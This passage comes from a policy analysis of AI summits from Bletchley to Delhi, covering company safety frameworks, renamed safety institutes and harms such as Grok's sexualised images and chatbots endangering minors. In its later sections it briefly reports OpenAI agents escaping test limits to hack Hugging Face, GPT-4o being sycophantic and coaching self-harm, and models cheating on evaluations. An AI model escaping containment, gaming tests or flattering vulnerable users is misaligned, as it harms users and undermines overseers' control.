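A government may invite companies because it wants their investment, or because only they can explain or change their models. It may also already agree with them. As Tran and colleagues note, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule can match one group's preferences without that alone establishing capture. To show influence, a researcher would need to know what the government would have done without the company's efforts. A series of dated drafts would help, especially if they showed that a safety clause disappeared after a company objected to it and no government had asked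 for the change.

Research on ordinary American rulemaking gives both sides some support. Tran and colleagues summarise studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court, so a company can get a detailed reply even when the agency rejects its request.

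There is strong evidence that companies have access to leaders at the AI summits, but the evidence that this gives them influence is mostly circumstantial. In Delhi, company heads met leaders while civil society groups were left out of the main discussions. However, the final declaration's paragraphs on security match a draft from before the summit.

### When companies ask for safety

A focus on safety can also serve commercial interests. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) says the first summit, at Bletchley, vilified open-source AI as a security risk. Large companies that keep their models private could benefit if governments restricted developers who let anyone download theirs. Mozilla has its own stake, since it promotes open-source technology. The Bletchley guest list also included several organisations that release open models, including Meta, Mistral and EleutherAI, so their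 side was represented.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make a broader version of this argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). As Tran and colleagues summarise it, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. A developer might, for example, offer its own safety tests as a reason not to pass a law. A summit devoted to safety could then still give the industry what it wanted, and the amount of discussion about safety would be a poor measure of how much harm was being prevented. This does not make every safety measure suspect, because whether a test prevents harm depends on who runs it and what happens when a model fails.

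In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went much further than voluntary standards and called on the United States and China to slow AI development together. In a letter published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the two countries agree on a "speed limit" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). At a minimum, he wanted both to promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that Presidents Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

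Both governments rejected a slowdown within days. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and that Amodei's letter "won't stop our progress". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the American debate "fear-mongering". In this case two of the most powerful AI companies asked for restraint and governments insisted on speed, which is the reverse of what the critics' first link describes.

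The companies may have commercial motives. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's letter was "self-serving editorializing", published just as Chinese models were catching up with American ones. Amodei also repeated in the letter that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, a restriction that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A joint slowdown would let the leading companies keep their positions while spending less to compete.

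A proposal can serve a company and still reduce danger, so a company's motive doesn't show whether its proposal is a good idea. Companies' spending is better evidence of their sincerity than their statements. Anthropic gave about $40 million to support candidates who favour stricter oversight. OpenAI's record is more mixed, because Altman called for a slowdown while the company's president was helping to fund the campaign for light regulation.

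The failed appeal shows that AI companies can't always get the policy they ask for, but it shows less about their power to stop rules they oppose. A slowdown needed two rival governments to agree, whereas a company may be able to block a bill by persuading only a few committee members.

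## What became of the safety promises and the safety institutes

Most of the safety work promised at Bletchley and Seoul continued after the summits turned to growth, but governments let one important task lapse, and several leading companies have weakened their pledges. We would expect such setbacks if the focus on growth had crowded out safety work. Britain, however, has moved its safety institute into the prime minister's office and given it more money.

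| Promise | Made at | State in late 2026 | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-led tests of new models before release | Bletchley | Britain and the United States both test, by voluntary agreement | Continuity |
| A scientific report on AI risk | Bletchley | Two full editions and two updates | Continuity, with lower standing |
| Proposals for severe-risk thresholds | Seoul, by ministers | None in any later summit declaration | Possible crowding out |
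| Published company safety frameworks | Seoul, by companies | 12 of 20 published by December 2025 | Partly kept, then relocation into law |
| A network of safety institutes | Seoul, by leaders | Active under a new name | Continuity |

### The missing risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit beyond which a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might set the limit at the ability to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. In May 2024, the ministers in Seoul planned to identify such thresholds with companies, civil society and academics. According to their statement on the Australian Government's website, they had the "ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit, less than nine months later.

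Neither the Paris declaration nor the Delhi one contains proposals for risk thresholds. In the Paris Call of November 2026, six governments promised a common framework for evaluating models but set no common risk thresholds. Officials in national agencies may have worked on thresholds without publishing the results, but the summits have not produced any in the two and a half years since Seoul.

Companies took up part of the task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, issued a paper on thresholds three days before the Paris summit opened and another on biosafety thresholds that May, according to its *Publications* page. Individual developers also wrote thresholds into their own safety policies. This is a weak form of relocation, because a company that sets its own limit can also change it.

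The lapse is the best candidate for crowding out at the summits themselves. Governments had written down a safety task with a deadline, and the next host had other priorities. But the United States also changed presidents three weeks before the Paris summit, which could have ended the work under any agenda. The task was also hard. Companies know their own models better than any ministry does, yet most still describe unacceptable risk in unmeasurable terms like "severe". A draft that French officials had received and set aside would be much stronger evidence of crowding out than the absence of a final text.

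### Which companies published a framework

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The companies promised to assess their models' risks before release, set thresholds for severe risk, and explain what they would do if a model crossed one. The most demanding promise, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), was not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit.

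METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline. More than half dated from that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, so at least seven companies published theirs between New Year and March. This timing suggests that the summit deadline prompted companies to publish.

Progress then stopped. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the same twelve in December 2025:

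| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If neither counts, 60 percent of the signatories kept the promise.

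The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, later checked seven of the twenty in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to June 2026. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral, based in Paris, is the leading developer in France, which hosted the summit that set the deadline.

Legal requirements may succeed where the summit failed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Mistral has signed the code. California also requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own, though it is unclear what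 would count as a violation. Bodies with more authority than the summit have therefore taken up a promise that began there.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall isn't due to missing science.

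Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. The required safeguards can be minimal. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says Nvidia gives its models risk scores from 1 to 5. A model that scores 4 needs a detailed risk assessment and a business leader's approval, and one that scores 5 needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's own ethics committee. These steps establish who must approve a model, but don't by themselves specify what would make it safe.

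Stelling and colleagues found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with aviation and nuclear power is harsh on a field only a few years old. They also scored what companies had written, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper.

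The Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers assessed companies' practices as well as their documents. They gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. For safety frameworks alone, Z.ai got a D− and Mistral an F; both had signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed, got the same two grades.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, the month of the Delhi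 summit.

There is a serious argument for letting a company make its pause depend on whether its rivals pause too. If a careful company stops alone, a careless one may simply take the lead, and then nobody is safer. The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and would not stop. But if every company sets this condition, none has to pause first, and the Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model becomes much weaker.

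This is the clearest case of commercial pressure weakening a safety commitment, since the companies themselves cited their competitors. But the companies made these decisions internally, and they would have faced the same competitors whatever ministers discussed in Delhi. Reviewing the Seoul pledges at a summit each year might have made it more embarrassing to weaken them, but that is a guess.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

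On 19 February 2026, eleven companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which consist of two voluntary promises. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and India's BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

The first commitment is to study how people use AI and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. The Indian government wants evidence about jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The second is to improve tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures.

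| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, later 20 | 11 |
| Main duties | Assess severe risks, set thresholds, publish a framework | Publish usage findings, improve multilingual tests |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Geneva summit, June 2027, for the usage findings |
| Must a company ever withhold a model? | Yes, if it can't keep risks below its thresholds | No |
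| Legally binding? | No | No |

A company can keep both Delhi promises without delaying a product. Nolan's article describes them under a heading about safety commitments. That label overstates the safety value of usage statistics, though governments could use them to spot job losses early.

A safeguard that works in English can fail in Hindi or Swahili, and someone seeking help with a weapon could exploit the gap. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a paper on multilingual tests for such risks, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits the promise of multilingual tests to years of research and advocacy. The promise could help people who speak smaller languages, who had little reason to feel protected by the English-centred tests of earlier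 summits.

The seven international companies on the Delhi list had all published Seoul frameworks, so their new promises added to the old ones. For those companies, the broadening account is right. But the six Seoul signatories that have not published a framework are all absent from the Delhi list, and the Delhi promises include no commitment to publish a missing framework.

The same could happen to the Delhi promises, whose first real test will be the Geneva summit. Companies are expected to report progress through existing channels, such as a questionnaire that the G7 countries set up under their Hiroshima AI Process. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted answers but Meta had not.

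### The British institute

At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that states would test new models before release. In April 2024, when safety was still the summits' main topic, Politico reported that many companies had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, said that companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures.

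The institute changed its name before solving that problem. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute, according to his letter to a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). The Paris summit had ended three days earlier, and Britain had refused to sign its declaration.

Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always done (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other programmes in his department would cover. Many observers took this as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias. For people worried about discrimination, the change is a loss unless those other programmes do as much, and naming them doesn't show that they will.

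For more extreme dangers, the mandate barely changed:

- In 2023, the institute's mission was to understand the risks of advanced AI and help make it governable, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It was to provide publicly accountable evaluations, including tests that only governments can run because they need secret information.
- In February 2025, Kyle listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.
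- In October 2025, a minister's written answer, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, still included risks from autonomous systems.

The work on fraud and abuse targets harms that people already suffer. Campaigners at Bletchley had complained that governments neglected these, and the renamed institute moved in their direction on crime, though not on discrimination.

The institute's output also suggests continuity. The AI Security Institute says its job includes testing leading systems before their public release, and it funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants. On 19 February 2026, the day India's prime minister formally opened the Delhi summit, the institute announced the first 60 projects of a programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Partners had brought the programme's total funding to £27 million.

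The AI Security Institute's political standing rose later in 2026. In July, the government under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, placed the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. In September, Jade Leung became both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). If attention is scarcest at the top of government, as research on agendas suggests, direct access to the prime minister is valuable.

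The institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, started in 2023 with £100 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The announcement gives no spending period, so the yearly increase is unclear. It would be £120 million if the institute spent the money in one year, but only £30 million a year if it spent it evenly over four.

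The Treasury presented the money as part of a growth plan, arguing that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. That Budget increased support for both growth and safety, but recent events probably did more than the economic argument to secure the money. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the plan to alarm over security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one incident in July, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments from companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face hack.

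### The American institute

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In October 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The first renaming changed the mandate more than the second. SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, published the tasks CAISI received in 2025. They included guidelines for measuring security, help with voluntary standards, and voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists much the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

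CAISI still leads evaluations of models that may threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus could discourage research on dangers that have not yet appeared, including loss of control over AI systems. But the staff evidently have some freedom, since CAISI's research blog covers models that cheat on evaluations, which is relevant to loss of control.

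Its other tasks serve growth and competition. CAISI assesses rival countries' systems, works for American dominance of international standards, and represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Even if the testing continues, this is a substantial change, because a body created to reduce AI's risks now also has the job of resisting some foreign attempts to reduce them.

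Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the 2025 change that innovators would no longer have to put up with limits imposed in the name of national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, saw the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group wanted the institute to survive and had an incentive to welcome whatever was left of it.

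Its reading has held up fairly well on testing. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June. Z.ai has never published the framework it promised in Seoul, so it has not explained its own limits.

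The American institute was short of money before the summits turned to growth. Its budget in March 2024 was $10 million, which observers considered small. The Biden administration asked for more, but Congress made cuts instead. The institute's low funding is therefore weak evidence that the Paris or Delhi summits crowded out safety work.

### The network and the newer institutes

In May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted an international network of institutes that would share information about models, monitor harms and incidents, and develop tests together.

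The network has kept working. Its members ran a joint exercise in July 2025 on testing AI agents, with attention to cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. That December they met again in San Diego, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. It published points of consensus and open questions about AI evaluations a week before the Delhi leaders' meeting.

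"Safety" has disappeared from the network's name, as it did from the names of the British and American institutes. The new name describes testing well, but monitoring harms and incidents less well. Joint exercises are good evidence that the technical cooperation survived, but not that members warn one another when something goes wrong. Six governments felt the need to promise such warnings again in the Paris Call.

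Governments created or announced nine of ten AI safety institutes between November 2023 and January 2025, before the Paris summit. France and India, the next two summit hosts, both announced theirs in the last days of January 2025. Only Australia's came later, in November 2025. This slowdown is consistent with growth crowding out safety, but at least eight of the eleven parties to the Seoul statement already had an institute by the Paris summit, so few were left to found one. Australia was one of the remaining three, and it acted nine months after the summits had supposedly shifted their focus to growth.

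| Institute | Created or announced | Known public funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023; £120 million more in 2026 |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million in March 2024 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 10–20 billion won a year, tentatively |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
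| India | January 2025 | Up to 200 million rupees to start |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

Most of these are starting budgets, so they show how unequally the institutes are funded but not how their funding has changed. Japan's institute employs about 23 people and South Korea planned for at least 30, but these are also single figures, so they can't be used to tell whether staff have been cut.

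### Why private investment is the wrong yardstick

Comparing these budgets with the sums that companies announced in Paris and Delhi shows very little about crowding out, because the ratio is about the same for British funding from before and after the summits turned to growth. Britain's extra £120 million is about a thousandth of the €109 billion pledged for French AI. So is the £100 million that Britain gave its taskforce in 2023, when safety was at the top of the agenda.

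Public money for growth makes a fairer comparison than companies' spending on data centres, because a finance minister could have given it to safety instead. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the British Budget of October 2026 included £140 million more for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. Alongside the £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the Budget gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate rogue AI agents. Across these three items, safety received £20 million more than growth, though there are other items on both sides.

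Safety work could also fall behind if testing costs rise faster than its funding, and the summits' focus on growth would not be the cause. In July 2026, the institute warned that cheap tests may understate how good a model is at hacking and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a thorough test becomes three times as expensive and the institute's budget only doubles, it can run a third fewer of them.

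### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley has continued after the agenda that produced it ended, and more has been published than was promised. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition by 96 experts in January 2025, two updates that autumn, and a second full edition in February 2026. Each full edition came out shortly before a summit.

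The International AI Safety Report has lost standing. In Seoul, ministers resolved to work together on future reports. In Paris, organisers presented the first edition in a back room. In Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration that never uses the word "safety" and therefore does not name the report.

Political support has narrowed as well. Thirty countries backed the project at the start, but the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition, TIME reported. Britain's science department published the first edition, and a report that depends on one government is easier to end than one funded by thirty. The lack of American support most affects the report's influence, because the United States has authority over most of the companies whose models the report assesses.

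## Attention to specific harms, one by one

Fake nude photographs of schoolgirls and instructions for making nerve agents are both AI safety problems, but different laws and agencies deal with them. A government can neglect one while doing more about the other, so the claim that growth crowds out safety has to be tested separately for each harm.

| Harm | At the summits | Outside the summits | Activity, 2023 to 2026 |
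|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery of children | Discussed in Delhi, but not in its declaration | New crimes, an EU ban, investigations on several continents | Rose sharply |
| Chatbots and minors | Discussed in Delhi, but not in its declaration | Lawsuits by nine US states, a 42-state subpoena | Rose sharply |
| Cyberattack and biological misuse | Prominent at Bletchley and Seoul, missing from the later declarations | State testing, company frameworks, the Paris Call | Rose, mostly on a voluntary basis |
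| Job loss | Observatories in Paris, retraining and usage data in Delhi | Mainly research | Rose, mostly as monitoring |
| Energy and environmental damage | An observatory in Paris, efficiency in Delhi | Local opposition to data centres, some disclosure rules | Rose, mostly as monitoring |

Law and enforcement grew fastest on sexual deepfakes and on chatbots that endanger children, which the summit declarations hardly touch.

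### What Grok produced

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

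Conger and two colleagues at the *New York Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted sexualised images of men and children too. It classed 65 percent of the sample as sexualised, which implies just over 3 million in total.

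The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the lowest figure is very large for less than two weeks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample doesn't support a claim that strong, because the Center also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, which are not always illegal.

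X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy*. Conger and colleagues found that the limits did not cover Grok's own app and website. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

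### How fast regulators acted

| Authority | First formal step | Days after 31 December | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Notice to X, 2 January | 2 | X had deleted images and accounts by 10 January |
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Investigation, 12 January | 12 | Open on 14 October, with no provisional finding |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | 26 | Open on 3 December |

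Other governments acted within weeks. Lawfare reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported that French ministers referred Grok images to prosecutors. California's attorney general opened an investigation shortly before X changed its rules, according to Andrews in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*.

India was quickest partly because it made demands before investigating. Sinha (2026) recounts in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy* that the ministry ordered X to stop the images, audit Grok's design and report back within 72 hours. X got two extra days, and officials found its reply short on detail. But Storyboard18 (2026) reported that the ministry had also threatened to remove the immunity that protects platforms from liability for what users post, and X soon assured the ministry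 that the flagged content was gone.

British law requires a slower process, in which the company can answer provisional findings before a final decision. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the investigation must not take "months and months", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Nine months later Ofcom was still gathering evidence, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had made X close a gap in its age checks for pornography, and it narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue but has not yet fined it over Grok.

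Pressure from Washington may have made regulators more cautious. According to Lawfare, the US State Department warned Britain that "nothing is off the table" over free speech. Sinha noticed that India's ministry was more measured than in earlier disputes with platforms. This fits the common-cause account better than the crowding-out account, because the pressure came from the US government rather than from a summit programme.

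The case does support one part of the critics' argument, that commercial pressure can lead directly to harm. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports X had produced under the EU's Digital Services Act and found no assessment of Grok in any of them. In one, X called the spread of child abuse imagery a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

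### What happened in New Delhi a month later

The Delhi summit opened on 16 February with deepfakes and child safety among its subjects. Kelly Forbes, who directs the AI Asia Pacific Institute, told AFP that child safety was moving up the agenda (*India hosts AI summit as safety concerns grow*, Prothom Alo). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute doubted that leaders would hold companies to account, and said promises at earlier summits had let the companies "grade their own homework".

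Kak was right about the official results. The Delhi declaration does not mention deepfakes, and xAI was not among the eleven companies that made voluntary promises there.

But India's government tightened its own law during the summit. Its rules on synthetic content require platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video. Sinha describes a version from late 2025 in which the label had to cover at least 10 percent of the display, and platforms had to find and remove unlawful AI content without waiting for an order. The final rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They dropped the minimum label size but gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content after an official order. At a briefing during the summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect praised India's measures as an example of proactive governance, according to CIOL (2026).

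On this harm, the host of the summit with the least safety language was also one of the most active regulators. It is hard to call a three-hour deadline neglect, though it has risks, since a platform rushing to comply may delete lawful criticism along with fake nudes.

The summit could still have helped with coordination. Regulators pursued X separately, and their international network has no enforcement powers. An Ofcom spokesperson said that differing national laws and limits on sharing information affect what the network's members can do together, according to Tech Policy Press' *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X Just Not Together*. Leaders from India, France and Brazil met in Delhi a few weeks after all three countries had taken up the Grok case. An agreement to share evidence would have been modest but useful, though the US government might have objected.

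### Laws on sexual deepfakes

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, soon after Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris summit. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That requirement took effect in May 2026, too late to help people whose intimate images were generated with Grok that January.

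According to Crowell & Moring, Britain's Online Safety Act had already made it a crime to share such images, and another law in 2025 made it a crime to create or request them. But Ofcom, the regulator, says it has limited power to act against some chatbots that people use on their own, outside a social network (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). In September 2026, it told platforms they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

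The EU passed its ban on "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, as part of a law meant to help business. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025 to simplify the EU's AI rules and make Europe more competitive, and its proposal did not include the ban. National governments added one in March 2026, after the Grok scandal, and the European Parliament included its own version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The governments and Parliament agreed on the law in May.

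John Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this kind of result. The focus on growth didn't crowd out the ban, and probably sped it up by providing a law to put it in. But that law gave companies more time to meet other AI requirements, which protect people whose injuries are harder to see. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, described both the extended deadlines and the ban as achievements.

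The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That day the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online. A first-day check is little evidence of how well the law will work, but the EU now has a ban to enforce. Vergnolle raises the more serious objection that the EU already had rules that should have stopped Grok, and that adding a ban is easier than using them.

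### Chatbots and minors

American states have led action against chatbots that harm children. In November 2025, families and other users filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously eager to please. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records, including records on its treatment of minors, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports. Florida also sued OpenAI that month.

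Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI on 14 October. They say it misled the public by presenting ChatGPT as safe while it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, some of them teenagers, in harming themselves. Some of the states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data unlawfully, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has introduced age-specific protections and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces dozens of private lawsuits, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

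The attorneys general come from both parties. They relied mostly on consumer protection law, so they didn't need a new AI statute or an international agreement. Kansas's Kris Kobach said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for Congress, The Free Press Journal reported. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, and senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors a month later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

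None of this shows that children are safer. Lawsuits often take years, and OpenAI might have added parental controls without the lawsuits. But enforcement grew steadily while the summits turned to growth, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the focus on growth were crowding out work to prevent harm.

### Hacking and biological weapons

Cyberattack and biological misuse lost the most space at the summits after Seoul, though official testing for both continued.

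After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Britain also put more money into safety work after the hack.

Biological misuse has had no such incident, and work on it still depends on official testing, company policies and promises like those in the Paris Call. The Seoul ministers had wanted common risk thresholds for it, among other dangers, but that work lapsed after their summit. Biological misuse is therefore the clearest case among the five harms where losing the summits' attention may have mattered. Even so, the damage was partial, because institutes that already had staff and budgets went on testing.

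### Jobs and energy

The Paris declaration gives more attention to jobs and energy than the Bletchley declaration does. The Bletchley declaration mentions employment only as an area where people use AI, and clean energy only as something AI might help with. The Paris declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has a separate paragraph on each subject. The two paragraphs total 118 words, compared with 69 for "Trust and Safety". Measuring attention to harm by counting the word "safety" would miss this difference.

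The signatories said in the same text that they had discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". This slightly overstates the novelty, since the ministers in Seoul had already encouraged developers to consider their energy use. But the observatories planned in Paris would go further by monitoring AI's effects on both energy and jobs.

Monitoring can show a government where help is needed, but it doesn't retrain workers or reduce the water used to cool data centres. Binding rules are more limited. For instance, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use but doesn't cap it. Local opposition to data centres has probably put more pressure on companies than any summit text.

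Energy differs from the other four harms because a growth agenda can add to the damage as well as distract from it. Data centres use power and water, and the hosts in Paris and Delhi celebrated plans to build many more of them. An observatory that measures the extra demand would offset only a little of the damage.

### Do visible victims explain the differences?

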